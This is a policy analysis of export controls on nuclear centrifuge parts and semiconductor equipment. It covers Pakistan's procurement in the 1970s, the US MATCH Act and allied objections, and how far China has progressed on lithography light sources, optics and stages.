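In 1977 the Ministry of Defence estimated that the first order of inverters could run enough centrifuges for ten weapons a year. If so, inverters had stopped being the scarce part before the ban began, and any delay must have come from rotors, bellows and other items. The much larger second order suggests that the Pakistanis needed more inverters, perhaps because they planned a bigger plant or expected breakdowns. Britain took 23 months, from December 1976 to November 1978, to close the gap in its rules,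 about as long as the delay that Williamson credited to the entire campaign.

Pakistan also changed its methods between orders. It bought through a West German consultancy the first time and a British agent the second, with a textile mill as cover. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* criticizes supply controls for overlooking such adaptation, which leaves governments reacting to each new technique after someone has used it.

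### The plant that France didn't deliver

At the same time, Pakistan was pursuing a second route to a bomb. In 1976 it signed a contract with France for a complete reprocessing plant, which would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. France cancelled in August 1978 after long American pressure. Pakistani agents then looked for equipment in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid so Pakistan could finish the plant itself, and the United States warned a dozen governments not to help. A specialist quoted by the Wilson Center said the French left an "empty shell", which stayed that way for decades.

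Pakistan's case is unusually close to a direct comparison because suppliers refused it both a whole plant and centrifuge parts in the same years. France could halt the plant by ending one contract, and French engineers on the site could report what was going on. No government had that kind of control or access with inverters. Pakistan began asking about inverters in 1975, before it signed the French contract, so the refusal of the plant can't have prompted its initial interest in centrifuges.

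The comparison is flawed for two reasons. Pakistan may have left the French plant unfinished partly because enrichment was going well enough. The American demarches of 1978 also mentioned another Pakistani facility that could have produced plutonium, so an empty shell at one site doesn't prove that the whole effort had stalled. Williamson rated the export-control campaign less successful against reprocessing than against enrichment.

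American officials also paid more attention to large plants than to parts. A British diplomat told a State Department official about the suspected centrifuge programme over dinner in Vienna in September 1977, but Craig finds no American reaction until the late summer of 1978. Even then, the department assured members of Congress that the problems of building centrifuges were "enormous" and that suppliers could restrict the purchases.

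### Seals and pressure gauges for Iran

The goods in a nuclear investigation can be as small as O-rings, which are simple sealing rings. In May 2011, border officers at Calgary airport found O-rings in a cargo shipment bound for Iran. In February 2014, police charged Lee Specialties, a company in Red Deer, Alberta, under Canada's sanctions and customs laws, according to Iran Watch's *Red Deer Company Charged for Unlawful Export of Goods to Iran* (2014).

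Because sanctions depend on the destination, they could reach rings that a list of "specially designed" parts would probably have missed.

The other case concerns pressure transducers, which convert gas pressure into an electrical signal and are used in enrichment plants and in machines that make computer chips. Electricity Forum's *Toronto man charged for trying to export nuclear technology* reports that Canadian police, after a joint investigation with the United States, charged a Toronto man with trying to buy and export transducers illegally. Charges are weak evidence about a nuclear programme. They show that somebody thought the parts were worth the risk, but not how many other shipments arrived or whether any centrifuge stood idle for lack of a transducer.

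### Could a determined state build centrifuges anyway?

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, makes the most far-reaching criticism of these controls. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by Kemp's count, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could probably assemble today. According to Kemp, lack of access to technology held countries back at first but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s.

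If Kemp is right, adding smaller and smaller parts to the lists can't prevent a determined state from enriching uranium, because the state can build a simple centrifuge that needs none of the listed parts. Kemp thinks governments should instead address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

If Pakistan could easily have done without imports, it is hard to explain why it spent years buying inverters, valves and bellows through agents in several countries. Kemp could answer that buying was merely quicker, but supporters of controls claim little more than that. Williamson's two years, if they are real, are the delay caused by making things that Pakistan would rather have bought, and a state can accept that delay and still get its bomb.

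Kemp's count covers only countries that worked on centrifuges, so it leaves out any governments that never began because they expected suppliers to refuse them. It also doesn't measure how much sooner the successful programmes would have succeeded if every part had been freely on sale. Building a few working centrifuges is also a smaller task than building the many that a plant needs, and a shortage of parts may matter most at that later stage.

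Kemp argues that the controls have weakened because the technology needed for nuclear weapons has stood still while countries' industrial skills have grown. This is the main difference from the Soviet chip industry, whose Western rivals kept improving. A centrifuge of 1960s design can still enrich uranium for a bomb, even though the newest plants are better. The controls therefore delay a nuclear programme and raise its cost, but once the centrifuges work, the state has the capability that suppliers were trying to deny it.

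## How do today's chip-equipment controls treat parts and whole machines?

Unlike centrifuges, chipmaking equipment keeps improving in ways that buyers can't ignore, so suppliers can renew their lead. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that five companies hold 80–85% of the world market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% in 2023. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments began by refusing finished machines to Chinese chipmakers. They restricted parts later, to differing degrees.

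### Whole machines first

In 2018 the Trump administration put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker, on the Entity List, which cut it off from American tools. According to McGuire, the firm nearly went out of business. The listing covered both American machines and parts, so the case can't show which loss did more harm.

In 2019 Washington persuaded the Dutch government not to export EUV scanners to anyone in China. This control was simple because it covered one machine, one manufacturer and one country. In 2020 the administration added SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to the Entity List.

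The EUV refusal left the previous generation of scanners on sale. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describe the result in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). Chipmakers can expose the same layer of a chip several times on an immersion DUV scanner, a method known as multi-patterning, and so print finer features than one exposure would allow. SMIC was selling chips of the 7 nm generation in 2022 without a single EUV machine. (Chip generations carry names in nanometres, and smaller numbers are newer.)

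Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process is 40–50% more expensive than that of Taiwan's TSMC, and that as few as one chip in five works. As with the Soviet bearings, a manufacturer willing to scrap enough of its output can make up for a missing machine by producing more.

### The rules of October 2022 and 2023

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the US should keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Biden administration published broad new controls the next month and strengthened them in 2023 and 2024. The controls were meant to stop China from making logic chips of the 14/16 nm generation or newer, and memory chips of comparable sophistication.

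The rules restricted both machines and parts:

- American firms could no longer ship a listed set of advanced tools to any buyer in China, nor sophisticated components specially designed for those tools.
- Chinese factories making advanced chips could get no American tools at all, even old models that anyone else in China could still buy.
- Sellers needed a licence for goods that they knew were meant for building chip tools in China.
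- Americans could no longer service equipment at the advanced factories, and US toolmakers ended both on-site and remote support there.

Whether a part needs a licence can depend on what the seller knows. A pump that fits many machines does not count as a specially designed component, but it needs a licence if the seller knows that the buyer is an advanced chip factory or plans to build chip tools with it. An American dealer who sells the same pump to a Chinese wholesaler might know neither, and so might not need a licence.

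McGuire notes that the administration could have banned every tool containing any American technology, which would have stopped nearly all sales of chip tools to China from any country. It chose a narrower list and asked its allies to join. Officials from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States reportedly reached an informal agreement in Washington in January 2023, but they have never published the details. Japan then controlled a broad range of equipment. The Netherlands began to require licences for advanced immersion scanners and, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, extended its controls in September 2024 to more equipment, including measuring and inspection tools. Chinese chipmakers stocked up in the meantime.

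### December 2024: the toolmakers

The Commerce Department had already restricted parts for Chinese chipmaking tools when the seller knew their purpose. In December 2024 it put most of China's toolmakers on the Entity List, so American suppliers could no longer sell them even ordinary parts without a licence, whatever the parts were for. It also listed 16 Chinese factories that it judged to be making advanced chips.

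The same package restricted more tools that are useful for both old and new chips, as well as software that could adapt older DUV scanners for multi-patterning. The software control is an attempt to block upgrades to machines that were exported legally. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, Chinese engineers have reportedly carried on using their own tools.

Two new foreign direct product rules extended American controls to goods made abroad. One covers the listed tools when they go to China, and the other covers anything shipped to advanced factories marked with a special footnote on the Entity List. A foreign product falls under either rule if it contains any American content, or any item, such as a chip, made directly with American technology. McGuire explains that the administration acted after learning that overseas subsidiaries of US and allied firms could legally sell equipment to factories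 that their parent companies couldn't supply.

Both rules exempt goods from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted factories in the three months after the rules came out, which McGuire takes as a sign that wider extraterritorial controls would work. This is thin evidence for that claim. The exemption kept ASML's and Tokyo Electron's home factories outside the rules, so nobody yet knows whether those companies and their governments would comply.

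### Affiliates, and a quiet 2026

The Entity List names organisations one at a time, and Chinese chip companies have many subsidiaries and sister firms. McGuire lists several factories linked to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, that were not on the list. Some were across the street from listed factories, so a seller could lawfully supply one but not the other.

In 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that extended the restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed ones. The rule would matter most for parts, which a firm can easily pass to a sister company. President Trump soon postponed it for a year in a deal in which China delayed its own controls on rare earth metal exports, according to Al Jazeera's *US senators unveil bill to keep Trump from allowing AI chip* (2025). China thus used controls on materials to loosen an American control on machines and parts. The postponement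 was due to end in November 2026 unless the administration extended it.

The administration did little to tighten equipment controls in early 2026. The journalist Karen Freifeld reported in April that it had held back updates to the controls and loosened the controls on advanced chips. The rule on overseas data centres that took effect in November covers chips, not the machines that make them. The main proposals to change how the controls treat tools and parts have come from Congress.

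### The gap over parts

McGuire's testimony compares what the United States refused to sell in November 2025 with what Japan and the Netherlands refused:

| | United States | Japan and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Listed advanced tools, to anyone in China | Refused | Refused, though some immersion scanners remain on sale |
| Other tools, to advanced chip factories | Refused | Only certain advanced tools refused |
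| Servicing at advanced chip factories | Refused | Mostly allowed |
| Parts, to Chinese toolmakers | Refused to most of the major firms | Allowed, except parts specially designed for tools barred country-wide |

The two columns are closest for finished machines and furthest apart for parts and servicing. One reason may be that governments can agree more easily on a list of a few dozen tools than on thousands of parts with other uses. Another is that Washington controlled parts mainly by naming customers, and its allies did not adopt the same list.

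There is some evidence of what the gap was worth to allied firms that sell finished tools. A congressional investigation that McGuire cites found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese buyers closed to American firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. Their total revenue from China grew by half, so those buyers' share of it more than doubled. Some of those buyers may have been expanding quickly anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many orders moved from American to allied suppliers.

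McGuire gives no similar figure for parts, but substitution seems easy, because Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems for chip tools, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing subsystems from several vendors. The formula from Clayton and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect if American firms supplied half of the subsystems that Chinese toolmakers import (an invented share). Withholding that half would raise the price of the bundle by about 15% if the subsystems were as replaceable as ordinary goods, and would multiply it by about 2.4 if they were as hard to replace as financial services. If allies joined and the coalition controlled 95%, the figures would rise to the 82% and factor of 47 calculated earlier.

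The allied gap also affects some machines differently from others. A Chinese chipmaker that was not on a restricted list could still buy some complete immersion scanners, while American firms could not sell parts to most Chinese toolmakers. In the worked example, refusing parts while the machine is still on sale does not delay the machine's users. Nobody in the three countries could sell China the most advanced etch tools, but Japanese and European firms could sell many of the subsystems a Chinese maker would need to build them. Blocking the complete machine while leaving parts on sale helps home toolmakers most. The allies did restrict parts specially designed for these etch tools, as they did for EUV scanners and the most advanced immersion scanners.

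### Tools and parts together, or tools first?

McGuire wants the Commerce Department to close all the gaps at once by banning sales to anywhere in China of every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size that all advanced chip factories use. Many factories making older chips use the same size, so the ban would also slow China's expansion in older chips. He prefers country-wide controls to lists of named companies because they are easier for officials to apply and leave fewer ways to divert tools within China.

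For parts, he would extend the foreign direct product rule for listed factories to all Chinese toolmakers, and suspend the exemption for the 33 countries. Any ally that adopted equivalent controls would get its exemption back. He says the United States built the coalition against Russia in 2022 the same way. He would also restrict foreign servicing through General Prohibition 10, an American rule against dealing in goods involved in an export violation. He reasons that any advanced Chinese factory has probably obtained equipment illegally.

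Fedasiuk and Torres would define controlled scanners by measurable physical properties, such as the wavelength of their light, the aperture of their lenses and how accurately they align one layer with the next. Licensing officers would no longer have to rely on a buyer's statement that a machine was for older chips. Fedasiuk and Torres also want a country-wide presumption of refusal for these scanners and an end to servicing those already in China.

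They accept that there is a real risk of China buying the restricted parts separately through other countries and assembling the machine at home. But they argue that assembling a scanner from parts is much harder and slower than buying one, so whole-tool controls should come first. They say controls on vital components "can, and should, follow in subsequent legislation". They would also try every diplomatic option before using foreign direct product rules on Dutch machines, whereas McGuire would suspend the allies' exemption and let them earn it back.

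Their argument is strong for lithography, where it is hard to turn parts into a working scanner. It is weaker for tools that Chinese firms already build. Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023, more than double their share in 2020. If a firm can already assemble a tool, a ban on the finished tool removes its foreign competitors, and the firm only has to find the parts. Much of the disagreement over which to control first therefore arises because the two sides are considering different machines, since McGuire writes about the whole range of chip tools and Fedasiuk and Torres write about scanners.

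The order in which controls are imposed also affects how long they delay a rival. The worked example favours starting with machines. But announcing that parts will be controlled later would prompt Chinese toolmakers to stockpile them now, and each year in between gives the toolmakers practice with good components. Parts, though, are harder to write rules for. Officials can measure a scanner's wavelength and accuracy, but little about a pump or valve shows whether it is meant for an advanced tool or an old one. A capability test that suits machines well would suit only some parts, such as light sources and lenses.

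### What the MATCH Act would do

Congress has taken up most of these proposals in the MATCH Act, which its sponsors introduced in April 2026 in two similar versions, the House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsored the Senate version.

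The bill puts tools and parts under one definition, which covers chipmaking equipment "or a component therefor" that China and a few other named countries can't make for themselves in sufficient volume and at comparable quality. Under the Senate text, volume is sufficient if it would meet 75% of current demand in those countries. Quality is comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be indifferent between the Chinese product and the market leader's, or would prefer the Chinese one.

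This is a foreign-availability test that counts only the rival's own industry as an alternative source. The 75% threshold favors keeping controls. If Chinese firms met 74% of demand for a part with products of equal quality, the part would still be covered, even though withholding the other 26% would raise its price by only about 6%, using Clayton and colleagues' figure for ordinary goods. The Senate text also bases the test on Chinese ability on the day the bill becomes law, so later progress might not remove an item from the list.

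Both original versions name some tools that must be covered, including all immersion DUV scanners and certain etch and deposition machines, but neither names a particular subsystem. The April rewrite, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), names several, directing officials to consider electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place with electric charge, as well as DUV light sources, optics, lasers, certain radio-frequency power generators, and the matching networks that feed a generator's power into the plasma. A June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's House sponsor offered for the annual defence bill, would make officials explain any item on that list that they left out.

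The bill would control ordinary parts based on where they are going. Every factory owned by a Chinese toolmaker would count as a covered facility, alongside the advanced chip factories, and the allies would have to deny these facilities everything that American law can control. That would close the gap in the last row of the table.

American jurisdiction is less certain over parts than over machines, however. McGuire argues that foreign firms can hardly design a tool to escape the foreign direct product rules, because every tool contains an advanced chip and nobody can make such a chip without American technology. A lens or a ceramic seal contains no chip. If a Japanese firm makes one without American equipment or know-how, Washington may have no jurisdiction over it, even though the bill covers any item that "can be made subject to" US rules. For the simplest parts, the bill's effect would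 depend on what allied governments agreed to do.

The servicing provision has been the most disputed. The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and maintenance advice. The original versions would have required a licence for servicing at covered facilities, with a policy of refusing applications. The April substitute kept the licence requirement but dropped the policy of refusal. It exempts existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run.

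### The 150-day clause

The bill gives allied governments a deadline to match American controls. In the Senate text the steps are as follows:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, officials identify the equipment and factories to be covered. Diplomacy starts immediately.
2. By day 90 they brief Congress on which allies have agreed.
3. By day 150 they certify, for each supplier country, either that it has adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm national security.
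4. Where diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must impose American controls on that country's tools, parts and servicing.

Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete steps. If a country later adopted equivalent controls, officials could lift the American ones, but they would restore them if the country relaxed its own. The April substitute set the deadline at 240 days, with a possible extension of 60 days.

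A law signed on 31 December 2026 would therefore take effect against an unwilling ally on 30 May 2027 under the 150-day clause, or on 28 August with the full extension. Chinese buyers could stockpile scanners in the meantime. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese buyers took close to 90 immersion scanners in 2024. At that rate, they could buy about 37 more in 150 days or 59 in 240. The real numbers would probably be smaller now, since China's share of ASML's revenue has fallen from over a third in 2024 to about a fifth. The bill requires officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling before they extend the deadline.

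Under the bill, Washington can also use parts to control a Dutch scanner, by "restricting the end-uses of essential components" that are already under American jurisdiction. ASML's DUV scanners use light sources from Cymer, a California company that ASML owns. Washington could stop ASML from selling these scanners to China by forbidding the use of Cymer's light sources in any scanner bound there.

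CoCom's history suggests that component controls can drive foreign manufacturers away from American parts. In the 1980s some avoided American re-export rules by buying their components elsewhere. McGuire thinks firms can't do this today, because they would have to remove American technology from the entire chip supply chain, which only China is trying to do. That may be right for the next few years, but a rule that let the United States block the sale of any machine with an American part would give Dutch and Japanese toolmakers a reason to start removing American technology too.

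### Allied objections and the defence bill

The Dutch government objects more to the US imposing controls on an ally than to the controls themselves. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government had told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" later that month (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). The cabinet maintains that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies export. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on each other.

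Money is also at stake for both the Dutch and the Japanese. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) notes that Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could be affected too. Under CoCom, an ally could refuse to agree to a proposed control. Under the MATCH Act, an ally could still object, but the control would follow anyway after the deadline. Supporters can answer that years of negotiation left the gaps that McGuire describes. Beijing also denounced the proposed curbs as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

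American companies disliked the first version almost as much. Freifeld reported that the early draft alarmed the industry because it went beyond aligning the allies and added new country-wide and company-based restrictions. After the bill's sponsor offered the milder substitute, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said it would limit China's access to "the most critical machines and parts" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

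Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. By mid-July the managers of the Senate's defence bill had included it in a package of amendments with two other measures on AI chips, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). But on 14 July a vote to open debate on the defence bill failed 50 to 46, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Democrats opposed it over the Iran war and the bill's cost, not over chip tools.

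In early December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the three chip measures to the final defence package. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described the version under negotiation as giving partners 150 days to align their controls. It would make companies such as ASML ask for American permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of banning the work. This version kept the original bill's short deadline and the April substitute's softer servicing rule.

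The bill was still not law on 8 December 2026, when IO+ reported that it might not make it into the defence package. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called it too broad and said it needed changes first. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was about to hold two days of talks in Washington to try to stop it. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. If the senators can't agree on amendments before the end of the year, they may take the bill up again in 2027.

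## How hard are lithography and etch subsystems for China to replace?

Denying Chinese toolmakers the subsystems named in the April rewrite of the MATCH Act slows them only until they can make equivalents or buy them elsewhere, which seems to take much longer for some subsystems than for others. Chinese firms are further along in etch overall than in lithography. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, they supplied more than 40% of the etch tools that Chinese factories bought in 2025 but only 18% of the lithography tools, mostly for older chips and packaging.

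### How a scanner prints

A scanner shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip. The projection optics shrink the image and cast it on a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. An etch tool later cuts the printed pattern into the material underneath. The finest line a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

R = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ depends on the chipmaker's process but can't fall below 0.25 for dense lines.

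The best immersion DUV scanners use 193 nm light and a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives a single-exposure resolution limit of about 36 nm. Without water between the lens and the wafer, the aperture has to stay below 1, and at 0.93 the limit is about 52 nm. EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light, and at an aperture of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nm. The names of chip generations no longer match any real dimension, and the finest lines on a 7 nm chip are roughly 20 nm wide. An immersion scanner can print lines that fine only by multi-patterning.

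The light source and optics limit a lithography machine's resolution. The stages and alignment sensors determine how much of that resolution is usable, because each exposure has to line up accurately with the pattern below it.

### Light sources

The light source of an advanced DUV scanner is a pulsed gas laser. An electric discharge in a pressurized chamber briefly joins argon and fluorine atoms, which emit 193 nm light as they separate. Cymer and the Japanese firm Gigaphoton dominate the market, according to TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source is easy but making one "that works very stably at such high power is difficult". Many pulses expose each spot on the wafer, and if they vary too much, the printed lines come out uneven.

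The leading Chinese maker of lithography light sources is Beijing RSLaser, which is backed by Huawei's venture capital arm, Habo. It has supplied light sources for older scanners from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's longest-established scanner maker. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) cites a Chinese report that SMEE's new immersion scanner also uses an RSLaser source. That would be a real advance, but nobody has published figures on how reliably the source runs in a factory.

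EUV light requires a different method, in which a laser hits falling droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma that emits the light. The German firm Trumpf makes the lasers for ASML's machines, and Cymer developed the source. ASML tried xenon before it settled on tin. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* points out that Chinese engineers can skip xenon because they already know that tin worked.

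Two Chinese research groups have reported progress on EUV light sources, according to Tom's Hardware. One, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, uses a solid-state laser and converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. A commercial source needs about 5.5%, so Lin's design would need 1.6 times as much laser power for the same output. The other group, at Harbin Institute of Technology, makes plasma with an electric discharge and has reached about 100 W, compared with roughly 600 W for ASML's production sources. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* describes the discharge method less favorably, as 15-year-old Western technology that is 20 times less powerful.

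A low-power light source mainly reduces a scanner's output. Suppose a scanner spends 10 seconds exposing each wafer and 10 seconds moving and aligning it, and so prints 180 wafers an hour. With a sixth of the light, exposure takes 60 seconds and output falls to 51 wafers an hour. A government might accept that for military chips, but it would need about 3.5 times as many machines to print the same number of wafers.

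### Projection optics

The projection lens of a DUV scanner is a column of very pure glass and crystal elements. McGuire told Congress that a defect the size of a bacterium would destroy the image. EUV scanners use curved mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses, because nearly everything, including air, absorbs EUV light. McGuire said that if one of these mirrors were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be less than two centimetres high. Some of the mirrors take months to make.

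The German optics company Zeiss says it sells its lithography optics only to ASML. The Zeiss subsidiary that makes the EUV optics works only for ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. Nikon makes the lenses for its own scanners, but it had only 1.3% of the immersion market in 2024. A Chinese toolmaker therefore has no ordinary supplier of lithography optics, even where no government forbids the sale.

A finished lens is hard to copy because examining it reveals its shape but not how to polish it or measure such small errors. The Bucy task force reached the same conclusion about reverse engineering in general. According to AI Futures Project, Zeiss also led the world in optics before work on EUV began, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university and state research projects.

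Several Chinese organisations are trying to catch up:

- Fujian Zhiqi Photonics is an ultra-precision optics maker that the crystal producer Castech spun off in 2022. A Huawei-backed fund bought 37% of it for about $15 million in 2023, which values the whole firm at roughly $40 million.
- The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on EUV optics.
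- Beijing Guowang Optical has reportedly finished a factory for scanner optics. The report comes from *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a discussion on an anonymous military forum, so it is weak evidence.

According to TNW, the clearest single test of whether China has a domestic supply chain for scanners is whether Zhiqi can make a lens that could replace the Zeiss one. A new factory wouldn't show that it does, because the hard part is making lenses of high enough quality.

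### Stages and alignment sensors

During exposure, one stage carries the mask and another carries the wafer beneath the optics, and the two must move in step at very high speed. The Dutch firm VDL is a key supplier of the wafer stage for ASML's EUV machines. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that this stage positions the wafer to within a nanometre and checks and adjusts its position 20,000 times per second. Modern scanners have two wafer stages so the machine can measure one wafer while it prints another.

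Alignment sensors find marks that earlier steps left on the wafer so that the machine can place the next pattern. ASML makes its own alignment sensors. According to tokenanalyst, a contributor to the same forum, some of the sensors and stage parts come from ASML's plant in Connecticut, which would put them easily within US jurisdiction.

Overlay is the misalignment between two layers of a chip. ASML's best immersion scanners have an overlay of 2.5 nm, an eighth of the width of a 20 nm line. The nearest public figure for a Chinese machine is 15 nm, three-quarters of that width, specified in a government contract that SMEE won in December 2025. The contract is for an older type of DUV scanner that needs much less accuracy, so the figure doesn't show the best that Chinese engineers can do.

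The Beijing firm U-Precision makes dual wafer stages. Senior figures in the industry said in a Chinese journal article, quoted by SemiWiki, that China had made "breakthroughs" in stages, EUV lasers and optics but still had to solve the problem of integrating them by 2030. The article gave no overlay or speed figures in support.

Chinese toolmakers and their customers also get most of their photoresist from abroad, so a scanner made entirely in China would still need Japanese photoresist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the type that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

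### The immersion scanner at SMIC

McGuire estimated in November 2025 that a factory with only Chinese tools probably couldn't make chips more advanced than 90 nm, a generation that dates from 2004. SMIC was already testing a Chinese immersion scanner that could change this. The Financial Times reported in September that the machine came from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with ties to Huawei. It prints 28 nm chips in a single exposure, and SMIC hoped to reach 7 nm with multi-patterning.

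TrendForce reported at the time that most of the scanner's components were Chinese but some were imported. New DUV machines typically need at least a year of adjustment before they are stable enough for production.

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making immersion scanners. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five.

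In September, the Financial Times instead described Yuliangsheng as a separate company aiming for 12 machines by the end of the year. Neither company has confirmed either version. ASML ships about 130 immersion scanners a year, so even 12 would be few by comparison.

The same Financial Times report, which TNW and TrendForce both summarize, said that Yuliangsheng's scanners use Zeiss projection lenses. Industry insiders thought the lenses could have come from the second-hand market in China. Some prototypes also have foreign light sources. TNW notes that a DUV scanner has about a dozen major component groups and that China lags in two, optics and light sources.

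That may understate the dependence. Tom's Hardware reported in August that many critical components still came from Japan and that supplier delays were holding 2026 output to about five machines. If so, a parts shortage is already limiting how many scanners China can build, although no government has banned most of these parts.

SMEE made the boldest claim in November 2026, when it said that Chinese suppliers provided more than 90% of the key components in its front-end scanners, the machines that print circuits on wafers, and that these scanners were moving into volume production (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). The figure is the company's own, and it doesn't account for how important each component is. The remaining 10% could be the lens and the light source, and the scanner can't work without them. In 2023 a shareholder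 said that SMEE had achieved a 28 nm scanner, then deleted the post. At a trade fair in 2026, SMEE said its 28 nm immersion scanner was in the last stage of testing with a customer.

Outside estimates put the Chinese machines close to where ASML stood in 2004 (analysts at the bank UBS), 2007 (AI Futures Project) or 2008 (a comparison by the Financial Times). These are rough guesses because nobody has published the machines' speed or overlay. Speed matters a lot. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute calculate that one of ASML's current immersion scanners could in theory expose 2.4 million wafers a year. To use invented figures, five Chinese scanners that each exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran 60% of the time would together expose about 2.6 million a year, slightly more than one ASML machine could in theory.

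Even slow and inaccurate Chinese scanners could help SMIC. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and only a dozen or so are highly demanding. If Chinese scanners took over some of the easier steps, SMIC could keep its ASML machines for the hard ones and increase its output of advanced chips without importing another scanner.

AI Futures Project estimated when China would have an immersion scanner that chipmakers use for large-scale 7 nm production. One method compares China's 2025 prototype with ASML's position in 2007. From that point, ASML took 8 years to produce a scanner capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took 11 years to start selling 7 nm chips made with such machines. Adding those intervals to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second method, based on how long the whole industry took, gives 2032 to 2038.

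The weakness of this forecast is that all its intervals come from the history of ASML and its customers. Chinese engineers can study the finished product, employ people who built it and count on state money, though they lack a supplier like Zeiss. UBS is more optimistic and expects Chinese firms to make immersion scanners in high volume in two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The two forecasts are compatible if the first scanners made in high volume are not yet good enough for 7 nm chips.

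### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. According to two insiders, the prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled nearly a whole factory floor. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, the engineers built a much larger one to get more power.

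The project depended on foreign parts and experience. The team took components from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. It also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates took apart components from DUV and EUV scanners and tried to put them back together. A camera filmed each desk, and graduates who succeeded received a bonus.

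Former ASML engineers led the work, some of them under false names. The insiders said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. Controls on parts don't prevent this, because people who retire or change jobs take their know-how with them.

The optics held the project back most. The team had struggled to obtain optics comparable to Zeiss's. The Changchun Institute made the prototype operational by feeding EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement.

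China's government wants working chips from the EUV prototype by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first EUV prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips in 2019. AI Futures Project judged the Chinese machine comparable to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006 to 2008, which suggests commercial-scale 5 nm production in 2037 to 2039. A few working chips in 2030 would be consistent with that, since ASML's customers also spent years making test chips before they could make a profit. UBS expects no viable Chinese EUV scanner within a decade.

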